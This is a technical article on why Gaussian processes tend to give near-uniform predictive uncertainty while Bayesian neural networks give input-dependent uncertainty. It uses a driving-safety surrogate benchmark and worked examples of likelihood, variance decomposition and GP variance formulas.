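# Uniform and input-dependent predictive uncertainty in Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, and what each shows on rare high-error inputs

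## What predicted uncertainty is, and what it must do to warn of danger

A surrogate model, or metamodel, is a statistical model that quickly predicts the results of slow simulations or expensive physical tests. Engineers run the simulation or test a few hundred or a few thousand times, train the surrogate on the results, and then use it to predict outcomes in untested situations. For each situation, many surrogates return a best guess at the outcome and a predicted uncertainty, which measures how far the outcome may lie from that guess. Someone responsible for safety would like to treat high uncertainty as a warning, which assumes that uncertainty rises where the system is likely to fail. How well this assumption holds differs between Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, two widely used probabilistic models.

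Automated driving clearly shows this need. In *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021) describe a driving scenario by a list of inputs, such as the car's speed or the gap to the vehicle ahead, each with a permitted range. Since the inputs are continuous, one scenario contains infinitely many possible tests, nearly all of them uneventful. To compare several kinds of surrogate, they simulated ten million tests in a simplified two-dimensional environment. A detailed simulation would allow far fewer. One of their scenarios tests a lane-keeping controller, and a run counts as critical if the car strays more than 3 m from its intended path. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), a Gaussian process fitted to simulation results guided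 the search to off-road events and planner failures with orders of magnitude fewer simulations than brute force.

Engineers have built such surrogates since the early 2000s. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers mostly use the predicted uncertainty to choose the next simulation, and make little effort to evaluate how good it is. Skipping that evaluation may be tolerable when a poor choice wastes one simulation, but it is harder to defend when people use the predicted uncertainty to decide which situations no one will examine again.

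### Mean, variance and likelihood

Let $x$ stand for the inputs that describe a situation and $y$ for its outcome, here the largest distance in metres by which the car leaves its path. The predictive mean $\mu(x)$ is the model's best guess. The predictive variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is the squared spread around that guess, and its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, is in metres again. Most of the models discussed below turn these two numbers into a full distribution by assuming a Gaussian, the bell curve:

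$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right)$$

The value of this curve at the outcome that actually occurred is the Gaussian likelihood of that outcome. It is high when the guess was close and the spread narrow. Training usually works with its negative logarithm, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, minimise for networks that output both a mean and a variance:

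$$\text{NLL}=\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}$$

The second term increases with the error, but less so where the predicted variance is large. The first term increases with the predicted variance, so the model cannot keep the loss low by predicting a huge variance everywhere. Kendall and Gal (2017) stress in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that the network learns the variance implicitly from the errors alone, so nobody has to supply the correct uncertainty for any input.

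Suppose the predicted deviation is 0.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the car strays 3.5 m, an error of 3 m. Leaving out the constant, the loss is −0.7 + 18 = 17.3. With a standard deviation of 3 m, it would be 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, about nine tenths lower, even though the predicted mean would still be a harmless 0.5 m. For a fixed error, the loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the error. On an ordinary run with an error of 0.1 m, increasing the standard deviation from 0.5 m to 3 m therefore raises the loss from −0.7 to 1.1.

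### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of predictive uncertainty that the model represents as randomness in the outcome, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right function or parameters, and more data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can know whether the next toss will give heads or tails, however many tosses they have seen. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

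The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. If a lane-keeping controller fails on wet roads but its listed inputs leave out the state of the road, failure looks random, however many more runs are recorded with the same inputs. Adding the state of the road removes that randomness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the effect of a missing feature as aleatoric as long as the set of features stays fixed, while Nemani and colleagues list missing input features among the causes of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) accordingly calls the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. This matters for safety work because "aleatoric" is easily taken to mean that further investigation is pointless, when it only means that the model, as built, treats the variation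 as noise.

The two kinds of model compute their uncertainty differently. A Gaussian process (GP), which engineers also call kriging, is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are assumed to correlate. The correlation is usually strong for similar inputs and weak for distant ones. The training data narrow the distribution to functions that pass near the observed outcomes, and at every input the values of those functions have a mean and a spread. The spread is small close to the training data and grows with distance from them. The usual GP adds a noise variance that is the same at every input.

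A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. Computing that distribution exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest networks, so practitioners approximate it with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution in its place; dropout, which switches off random neurons during prediction; or sampling methods. Each draw of the weights gives a complete network with its own prediction, and the spread of these predictions represents epistemic uncertainty. Many BNNs also have a second output, called the variance output, that predicts the noise variance for each input.

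A rule from elementary probability, the law of total variance, adds the two parts together. Let $\theta$ be one draw of the weights, and let that network predict the mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma^2_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\mu_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

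The proof starts from the average of $y^2$ for a given network, which is $\sigma^2_\theta+\mu^2_\theta$. Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the average noise variance plus the variance of the means. For example, three equally likely networks, each with a noise variance of 0.05 m², might predict deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 m for one test. Their means have a variance of 0.06 m², so the total variance is 0.11 m² and the standard deviation is 0.33 m. If the same networks predict 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 m for another test, with the same noise variance, the total variance rises to 0.72 m² and the standard deviation to 0.85 m.

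Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested the value of separating epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty on an artificial problem whose noise varied with the input. They drew 750 points, clustered in three places with few in between. The epistemic uncertainty revealed where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty, measured here by entropy, did not. Most users nevertheless see the total and would set their threshold on it.

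### Uniform uncertainty and constant noise

Predicted uncertainty is homogeneous when it is nearly the same for all inputs, whatever the actual error, and heterogeneous when it differs clearly between inputs. One measure of this variation is the coefficient of variation, which Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, compute as the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations divided by their mean. Predicted standard deviations of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 m give a coefficient of 0.1, while 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2 m have the same mean but give a coefficient of 1.2. Levi and colleagues point out that a single value for all inputs can match a model's average error perfectly and still give no information about any one case.

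"Homogeneous" and "heterogeneous" describe the total predicted variance, whereas "homoscedastic" and "heteroscedastic" describe the model's assumption about the aleatoric part alone. Noise is homoscedastic if the model assumes the same noise variance everywhere, and heteroscedastic if the noise variance may depend on the input. The literature does not always make this distinction. For example, *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) applies "homoscedastic" to predicted uncertainty that happens to be constant.

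Neither property implies the other. The three networks above had constant noise, but their total spread more than doubled from one test to the next. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) also uses one fixed noise variance in its experiments, so all variation in spread between inputs comes from the epistemic part. The total spread can also stay the same while the noise varies. If the noise variance is 0.20 m² at one input and 0.05 m² at another, and the epistemic variance is 0.05 m² and 0.20 m² respectively, the total standard deviation is 0.5 m at both.

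The choice between constant and input-dependent noise is also separate from the choice of model family. *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis of seismic fragility curves using kriging* (2022) compares two GPs, one with constant noise and one with input-dependent noise, trained on 500 simulated responses of a structure to earthquakes. The input-dependent GP's intervals covered the observed data at rates closer to the nominal ones. Both GPs underestimated the strongest responses, but the constant-noise GP's predictions were closer to the truth there. This is reason enough not to assume by default that the more flexible noise model is safer.

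Variation in predicted uncertainty is not useful in itself. A program that assigned random variances to its predictions could have a high coefficient of variation without giving any useful warning. *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (2019) cautions that more varied estimates are not necessarily more accurate, and Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, count variation as an advantage only where some inputs are harder to predict than others. To warn of danger, the variance must be larger where the errors are larger, but this alone is not enough.

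### Dangerous, badly predicted and uncertain inputs

Three sets of inputs are easy to confuse. The critical set contains the inputs whose outcome breaks the safety limit. The high-error set contains those where the prediction is far from the outcome, in either direction. The high-variance set contains those where the predicted variance is large. Only the high-variance set can be identified before the test, so a flag based on variance works only to the extent that this set overlaps the critical set. Good agreement between variance and error does not guarantee that overlap, because a model's large errors can all fall on harmless runs.

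Suppose that 10 of 10,000 untested situations are critical and that an engineer inspects the 500 with the largest predicted variance. If variance were unrelated to danger, those 500 would contain 0.5 critical cases on average. If they contain four, the engineer has found eight times as many as expected by chance, but six remain uninspected. When predicted uncertainty is nearly the same for every input, the ranking depends on tiny differences, and there is little reason to expect those differences to track danger.

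The predictive mean carries information about danger as well, and a better rule uses both numbers. If the outcome is critical above a limit $c$, the Gaussian assumption gives

$$P(y>c\mid x)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. With a mean of 0.5 m, a standard deviation of 0.5 m and a limit of 3 m, the limit lies five standard deviations above the mean, and the probability is about 3 in ten million. A model that gave this prediction for every one of ten million tests would imply about three critical outcomes among them all.

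The invented cases below show how the sets can differ. An error above 1 m counts as large, and so does a standard deviation above 0.8 m.

| Case | Mean (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Outcome (m) | Critical | Large error | Large variance | Probability above 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure foreseen | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | yes | no | no | over 99.9% |
| Harmless run, poor guess | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no | yes | no | 5% |
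| Harmless run, noisy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | no | no | yes | 1% |
| Departure missed, wide spread | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | yes | yes | yes | 11% |
| Departure missed, narrow spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | yes | yes | no | 3 in ten million |

A threshold on variance flags the noisy but harmless run and misses the departure that the model predicted. The probability rule fixes this, because a mean beyond the limit is enough to trigger it. But it still misses the last case, a rare high-error input where the outcome lies six predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean. When the mean is wrong in this way, only the variance can trigger the rule. The standard deviation would have to be about 1.1 m instead of 0.5 m for the probability to reach even 1 percent.

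The figure of 3 in ten million also depends heavily on the shape of the Gaussian's tail. A distance from the path cannot be negative, but a Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 m puts 16 percent of its probability below zero. Winkelmann and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussians are a poor fit for safety metrics that converge to zero, and suggest that distributions with wider tails might do better.

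Averaging over networks can also hide disagreement about whether the car will leave the lane. If 49 of 50 sampled networks predict a deviation of 0.43 m and one predicts 4 m, all with negligible noise, the combined prediction has a mean of 0.5 m and, by the law of total variance, a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the same numbers as above. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace such a mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance to make probabilities easier to compute. Here that Gaussian puts the chance of leaving the lane at 3 in ten million, although one network in fifty predicts that the car will leave it. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that the variance split, though exact, has the general weakness of summarising uncertainty by second moments alone.

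## The driving-safety study that compared the two kinds of model

The driving benchmark by Winkelmann and colleagues is the most direct source for the contrast between homogeneous uncertainty in GPs and heterogeneous uncertainty in BNNs. The preprint dates from 2021 and the journal version from December 2022. A correction in the same issue, *Corrections to "Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios"* (2022), changes four symbols but does not alter the results.

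According to Winkelmann and colleagues, most earlier methods for selecting driving tests relied on GPs, usually with three inputs or fewer, and nobody had yet tried BNNs. Engineers treated the surrogate as one component of a larger procedure and did not question its predictions. The researchers wanted to know how good those predictions were.

### Scenarios, models and scores

The comparison covers four scenarios, each with its own safety limit. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their current speeds.

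| Scenario | Inputs | What happens | Critical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Braking | 5 | The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes hard | Minimum time to collision is below 0.1 s |
| Following | 13 | The vehicle ahead accelerates, holds its speed, then brakes | Minimum time to collision is below 0.1 s |
| Lane Keeping | 15 | The car follows a curved road where obstacles can hide the lane markings | The car strays more than 3 m from its intended path |
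| Parking | 20 | A vehicle hidden behind two others suddenly leaves its parking space | The car collides at more than 10 km/h |

The outcome in Parking is awkward to predict because a surrogate has to learn distance and speed as a single function. Positive values give the smallest distance to another vehicle, zero means a collision after the car has stopped, and negative values give the car's speed at impact. Winkelmann and colleagues remark that engineers designed such metrics for human intuition, and that more continuous ones would be easier to model.

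The simulator adds Gaussian noise to the car's sensor signals, so two runs with the same listed inputs can end differently. Some of the variation in the data is therefore real randomness.

They trained four types of model:

- The GP uses a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 0.5, which suits rough functions. Each input has its own length scale, the distance over which correlation fades, and the noise variance is the same everywhere.
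- The deep GP is a small network whose units are themselves GPs.
- The extra-trees model combines 100 randomised decision trees.
- The BNN is a single network with five hidden layers, a mean output and a variance output. It uses concrete dropout, a form of dropout that learns how often to switch neurons off, and combines 50 random passes into each prediction.

The training tests for the results below came from a Sobol sequence, which fills the input space evenly. The training set grew in ten steps, up to 5,000 tests for Emergency Braking and 10,000 for the other scenarios. Winkelmann and colleagues repeated every experiment 50 times with different random seeds and scored the models on separate, randomly drawn reference tests.

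They used two scores. The likelihood is the geometric mean of the Gaussian likelihoods of all $N$ reference outcomes, so it equals the exponential of minus the average NLL. The root mean squared error (RMSE) ignores the predicted variance:

$$L=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i)\right)^{1/N}\qquad\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-\mu(x_i)\big)^2}$$

A high likelihood is good and a high RMSE is bad.

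### Results with evenly spread tests

The BNN had the highest likelihood in three of the four scenarios, whatever the number of training tests. With few training tests, the models sometimes differed only marginally. The likelihood of some models grew only logarithmically with the number of tests, which suggests that they would need orders of magnitude more tests to catch up.

The GP and the deep GP often matched or beat the BNN and the extra-trees model on RMSE, despite having lower likelihoods. Winkelmann and colleagues interpret this mismatch as a sign that the BNN and the extra-trees model attach suitable uncertainties to their errors.

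Suppose a model is wrong by 0.1 m in 90 of 100 tests and by 1 m in the other 10.

| Predicted standard deviation | RMSE (m) | Likelihood (per m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 m everywhere | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 1 m everywhere | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 m on the easy tests, 1 m on the hard ones | 0.33 | 1.92 |

With homogeneous uncertainty, the best constant standard deviation here is 0.33 m, which gives a likelihood of 0.73. Matching the standard deviation to the error raises the likelihood to 1.92 without improving any prediction. But a constant that is too large also lowers the likelihood, to 0.38. If a model has a good RMSE and a poor likelihood, it is therefore impossible to tell from these two scores alone whether its uncertainty is homogeneous or just has the wrong overall scale.

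### How the authors inferred homogeneous uncertainty

The more specific evidence is a set of scatter plots for Parking, one for each model after training on 10,000 tests. The horizontal axis gives the true outcome and the vertical axis the predicted mean, so a perfect prediction lies on the diagonal and the vertical distance from the diagonal is the error. The colour of each point shows how unlikely the outcome was under the model's own prediction. To compute it, one widens an interval around the predicted mean until it just reaches the true outcome, and takes the probability that the Gaussian leaves outside:

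$$r(x)=2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{|y-\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)}\right)\right)$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the size of the normalised residual, which is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. An outcome 2.58 standard deviations from the mean has $r=0.01$.

If $\sigma$ is the same for every test, $r$ depends only on the absolute error. So does the Gaussian likelihood, because $\log\sigma$ is constant. With a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, an error of 1 gives $r=0.62$ and an error of 6 gives $r=0.003$. The colours then form bands parallel to the diagonal. If the standard deviation rises to 6 where the error is 6, that point gets $r=0.32$, and a prediction far from the diagonal no longer looks especially unlikely.

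The likelihood of a prediction correlated closely with its absolute error for the GP and the deep GP. Winkelmann and colleagues inferred that the two models' predicted uncertainties were uniform, and attributed this to the usual GP's distance-based spread and constant noise variance. They wrote more cautiously that the BNN and the extra-trees model "potentially" predict higher uncertainty where errors are higher.

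Constant uncertainty produces the pattern in the plots, but varying uncertainty can too. If the standard deviation were $1+0.2\,|y-\mu|$, it would be 1.2 for an error of 1 and 3 for an error of 10, which is useful variation. Yet $r$ would still fall steadily with the error, from 0.40 to 0.0009, and the points would still line up in bands. The plots therefore show that the GP's uncertainty did not grow in proportion to its errors, but not that it was constant. Winkelmann and colleagues do not report the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations or their correlation with the errors. The plots also cover only one scenario and one run per model, the run whose likelihood was closest to the median.

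Even so, the GP plots show no sign that the variance rose enough on the badly predicted tests to make them stand out in a ranking.

### Lane Keeping and Parking

Heterogeneous uncertainty had a drawback in Lane Keeping. In rare runs, under certain conditions, the lane-keeping controller becomes unstable and the car strays far from its path. The BNN gave large standard deviations for these runs, but its predicted means did not follow the actual deviations. Its likelihood remained competitive, but its RMSE was poor. Winkelmann and colleagues concluded that the network was flexible enough to treat the rare events as noise.

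The invented example above shows how a score can reward this. Suppose a second model halves the error on the ten hard tests, from 1 m to 0.5 m, and predicts the best constant standard deviation, 0.18 m. Its RMSE is 0.18 m, compared with 0.33 m for the first model, which predicted the hard tests badly but gave them a wide spread. Yet the second model's likelihood is 1.31 and the first model's is 1.92, so choosing by likelihood would select the model that predicts the dangerous runs less accurately.

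The BNN treated these events as noise, which may be partly correct. The sensor signals were noisy, and Winkelmann and colleagues suggest that outcomes may be more random close to a point where the vehicle's decision changes. A controller near the edge of stability might recover in one run and fail in the next with the same listed inputs. Rerunning a few unstable tests with fresh sensor noise would show how much of the deviation is random and how much the inputs determine, but the paper reports no such reruns.

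A BNN that mispredicts the mean can still flag a dangerous run if it gives that run a large standard deviation. Whether this would have worked here depends on how many harmless runs received an equally large standard deviation, which the paper does not report. The Lane Keeping result does show that a good likelihood does not prove the predicted mean is right, so the mean cannot be relied on alone.

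For parking, only about 10 of the 10,000 training tests were critical. All four models predicted critical tests poorly, which Winkelmann and colleagues consider plausible given so few examples. Many outcomes had a very small $r$, which indicated that none of the models was well calibrated.

Because critical tests are so rare, the likelihood over all tests is also a limited measure of how well a model predicts them. Suppose one test in a thousand is critical, and one model's log-likelihood on each critical test is worse than a rival's by 100, an enormous margin. This lowers its average log-likelihood over all tests by only 0.1, and the likelihood per test by about 10 percent. A small advantage on the other tests would offset that. The BNN's lead in three of four scenarios therefore mostly reflects ordinary driving. When Winkelmann and colleagues then selected training tests near the safety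 limit, predictions for critical tests improved so much that the selection appeared to matter more than the type of model.

### The authors' advice and how far it carries

Winkelmann and colleagues recommend flexible models such as BNNs early in development, when simulations are cheap and nobody yet knows where the problems are. Later, when tests are expensive, data are scarcer and calibration matters more, they recommend GPs as a source of evidence for validation and release. They describe the BNN as very good on most tests but rather poor on a small fraction, and the less flexible models as less impressive but reliable on almost all. The BNN was also often worse calibrated than the other models.

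Training time supports the same order. The BNN took about half an hour to train on 500 tests and hardly longer on 10,000, while the GP took 6 seconds on 500 and about two minutes on 10,000. That difference can determine which model a proving-ground team chooses if it wants to refit its surrogate after every small batch of tests.

In a related paper the same year, *Transfer Importance Sampling*, Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022) tested in stages. They explored a vehicle's behaviour in a cheap, scalable test setup, then used what they learned to design tests in a more trustworthy one. This was more efficient than using the trustworthy setup alone when tests there were prohibitively expensive. The result supports staging the tests, but not switching from a BNN to a GP between stages, because the surrogate in that paper was a GP.

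GPs are still commonly preferred when reliability matters. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) leaves BNNs out of its main discussion because, in many practical settings, their uncertainty estimates are not yet as reliable as those of GPs. It cites studies from 2021 to 2023 for this, so the judgement rests on older evidence than the review's date suggests.

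Winkelmann and colleagues read the Parking plots as showing that their GP assigned nearly the same standard deviation to harmless tests and crashes. Someone who follows their advice and validates with a GP gets steadier probabilities, but "reliable" here does not mean that the variance will flag dangerous inputs. They add that the risks predicted by any of these models "should be treated with caution".

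The contrast may not hold for other versions of these models. The "BNN" was one dropout network with a variance output. Other approximations, such as sampling the weights or training several networks as an ensemble, might behave differently. Winkelmann and colleagues avoided ensembles only because training them takes a lot of computation. The GP had one type of kernel and constant noise, whereas the network could vary its noise with the input. Some of the apparent difference between the model families may come from this difference in noise alone.

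The tuning may also have favoured the BNN. For each model, Winkelmann and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest likelihood on the reference tests, then compared the models using the same score and the same kind of data. They used one set of settings per model across all scenarios, which limits overfitting. But such a search can improve a network with adjustable layer widths, dropout and learning rate more than a GP with only a handful of options. Likelihood also penalises a wrong mean less heavily than RMSE does when the predicted spread is wide.

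### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the benchmark or another comparison of GPs and BNNs on its public dataset. Since the study, the dataset has gained a sixth scenario, in which a child steps into the road. Several later works test parts of the contrast on other problems.

*Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis by Montero González (2025), also dealt with rare parking failures. It compared a BNN with an ordinary network at predicting whether a learned parking controller would fail, on data where only 2 percent of cases were failures. The BNN did no better on the standard summary measures of classification, but a search guided by it found 27.8 percent more failures over 50 experiments. The comparison did not include a GP. The BNN predicted failure or success directly and had no variance output, so it could not attribute failures to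 noise by predicting a larger noise variance, as the Lane Keeping network did.

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the same two scores as Winkelmann and colleagues, RMSE and log-likelihood. They ran 2,331 trials on a real robot arm and tested how well a surrogate could predict the results from at most 100 of them. They compared a GP, a dropout network with a variance output, and an ensemble of networks. The two scores again ranked the options differently. Considering both, the best combination was the ensemble with a rule that selects trials on which its members disagree. With so few training trials and only three factors to vary, this study is much closer to the small-data end of the driving benchmark, where the models were sometimes hard to tell apart.

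Newer work supports the finding that GPs with constant noise give near-uniform uncertainty, at least on simple problems. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) fitted two GPs to a standard set of 133 measurements from a simulated motorcycle crash. The ordinary GP gave almost constant uncertainty, while a GP with input-dependent noise gave wider intervals where the measurements scatter most. In a one-dimensional test, *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) found the same difference in uncertainty, though the predicted mean hardly changed. Both results suggest that the noise model accounts for much of the uniformity.

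Dropout networks do not always produce clearly heterogeneous uncertainty. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained a network with concrete dropout but no variance output on 85 simulated crashes of a bumper beam and tested it on five more. The worst-predicted crash had the widest uncertainty band, averaging 15.3 mm, and Chavare considers this the behaviour engineers need. But the narrowest band, 12.6 mm, belonged to a crash with a larger error than two others, and the rank correlation between band width and error across all five was only 0.2. The band widths also varied little, with a coefficient of variation below 0.1. Five crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, but by the measure introduced earlier, the network's uncertainty was close to homogeneous across them.

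The closest successor to the driving benchmark is *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA. It compares a GP-based model with concrete dropout on computer-aided engineering (CAE) problems in car aerodynamics, airflow around wings and full-vehicle crashes. The GP works on features that a neural network extracts from the shape of the car, and a small additional network predicts a noise variance that depends on the input. The dropout network has no variance output. In the driving study, by contrast, only the network had input-dependent noise.

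The results also partly reversed. On car aerodynamics, Tangsali and colleagues measured how well the predicted standard deviation ranked errors across a car's surface. For the body style used in training, the rank correlation was 0.73 for the GP and 0.56 for dropout. The GP's epistemic part alone reached 0.61, but it was only about a tenth as large as the total standard deviation, so most of the spread came from the learned noise variance. On the crashes the order changed again, with 0.35 for dropout and 0.21 for the GP, whose epistemic part was slightly higher where errors were lower. On this evidence, whether uncertainty is homogeneous or heterogeneous depends on the noise model and the problem, not on the model family.

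These correlations mainly concern which parts of a simulation to distrust. A person deciding which whole tests to inspect needs uncertainty that is higher on the tests with larger errors, and neither model provided it. In two of the seven held-out crashes, the vehicle structure's rebound dominated the motion. The GP's error on those two was 3.54 times its error on the other five, but its predicted uncertainty was 0.99 times as large. For dropout, the error was 1.77 times as large and the uncertainty 0.89 times. Seven crashes make a small sample, and the GP's predictions were poor in general, with an RMSE of 59.5 mm against 30.5 mm for dropout. But this GP had the input-dependent noise that the driving study's GP lacked, and its uncertainty still did not rise. All seven designs lay within the range of component thicknesses covered in training, so a model whose uncertainty depends on distance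 from its training data would not necessarily be more uncertain about the two difficult ones.

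## Using a Gaussian process: why its uncertainty stays nearly uniform, and how to change that

Neither the GP in the driving study nor the one in NVIDIA's crash study gave clearly higher uncertainty on the tests it predicted worst. One cause is the variance formula, which contains the training tests' inputs but not their outcomes.

### How a GP computes its mean and variance

Suppose an engineer has run $n$ tests and collected the outcomes in a column vector $\mathbf{y}$, after subtracting their average so that the GP can start from a mean of zero. For a new input $x$, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on GPs, derive

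$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^\top\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^\top\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=v(x)+\sigma_n^2$$

- $k(x,x')$ is the kernel, the assumed covariance between the function's values at two inputs. $k(x,x)$ is therefore the variance at $x$ before any data, called the prior variance.
- $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs.
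- $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is the column of kernel values between the new input and each training input, and $\top$ turns it into a row.
- $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance, the same for every input. The identity matrix $I$ places it on the diagonal of $K$.
- $v(x)$ is the variance of the function at $x$, the epistemic part. Adding the noise gives $\sigma^2(x)$, the predictive variance of an outcome.

The predictive mean at $x$ is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{y}$, with weights $\mathbf{w}=(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$. The predictive variance does not depend on the outcomes. To see why, take the error $f(x)-\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{y}$, where $f$ is the unknown function. Its covariance with the training outcomes is $\mathbf{k}(x)-(K+\sigma_n^2 I)\mathbf{w}$, which is zero by the choice of $\mathbf{w}$. Because the error and the outcomes are jointly Gaussian,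 zero covariance makes them independent, so the error has the same variance whatever the outcomes were.

A small example uses the squared-exponential kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp\left(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2\right)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far correlation reaches. Let $\ell=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.01$, with training inputs at 0 and 1. Halfway between them, at 0.5, the kernel value with each training input is 0.882, and the two training inputs have a kernel value of 0.607 with each other. The formula gives

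$$v(0.5)=1-\frac{2\times 0.882^2}{1.01+0.607}\approx 0.036$$

The predicted mean at 0.5 is 0 if both outcomes are 0, and 5.5 if they are 0 and 10. The variance is 0.036 in both cases, although most engineers would be much less sure of what happens between the two points if the outcome jumped from 0 to 10. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) call this property clearly undesirable because two very different functions get intervals of the same width.

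Repeating a test does not help by itself. *Multiple output samples per input in a single-output Gaussian process* (2023) points out that the variance also ignores how closely outcomes at the same input agree. Ten runs of one lane-keeping test that all end 0.5 m from the path give the same predicted variance as ten runs that end anywhere between 0 and 4 m from it.

### How outcomes enter through fitting

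All of this holds for fixed hyperparameters, the numbers that set the kernel and the noise. In practice, users fit them to the outcomes, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood. This is the probability density that the GP assigns to all training outcomes together, before it has learned from them. With $A=K+\sigma_n^2 I$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y})=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}-\tfrac12\log|A|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

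The first term penalises hyperparameters under which the outcomes would be surprising. The second penalises those that allow for almost any outcome.

The simplest hyperparameter is an overall scale $\tau^2$ that multiplies the whole matrix $A$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau^2$ to zero gives the maximum likelihood estimate

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}$$

The factor $\hat\tau^2$ then multiplies every variance but leaves the mean unchanged. Gramacy notes in *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of a textbook on surrogate models, that this scaling is how the outcomes come to affect the predicted uncertainty.

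The outcomes affect the uncertainty at every input at once. In the example, outcomes of 1 and 1 give an estimated scale of 0.62, while outcomes of 1 and 10 give 69. The table shows the resulting standard deviations of the function.

| Input | Variance before scaling | Standard deviation, outcomes 1 and 1 | Standard deviation, outcomes 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
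| 2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.3 |

The extreme outcome occurred at input 1, but the standard deviation rises by the same factor of 10.6 at every input. Their ranking by uncertainty does not change, so an engineer who inspects the most uncertain tests first would inspect the same ones as before.

One extreme outcome dominates the estimate when there are only two tests, but has almost no effect in a large dataset. The quantity $\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ equals the sum of squared normalised residuals when the GP predicts each outcome from the ones before it, so $\hat\tau^2$ is their average. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 tests have an average squared residual of 1, and the other 10 are critical, with outcomes 20 standard deviations from the prediction. Then $\hat\tau^2$ is about 1.4, which makes every standard deviation 18 percent larger. The critical outcomes are still 17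 standard deviations from the prediction, and the intervals for the 9,990 ordinary tests are slightly too wide.

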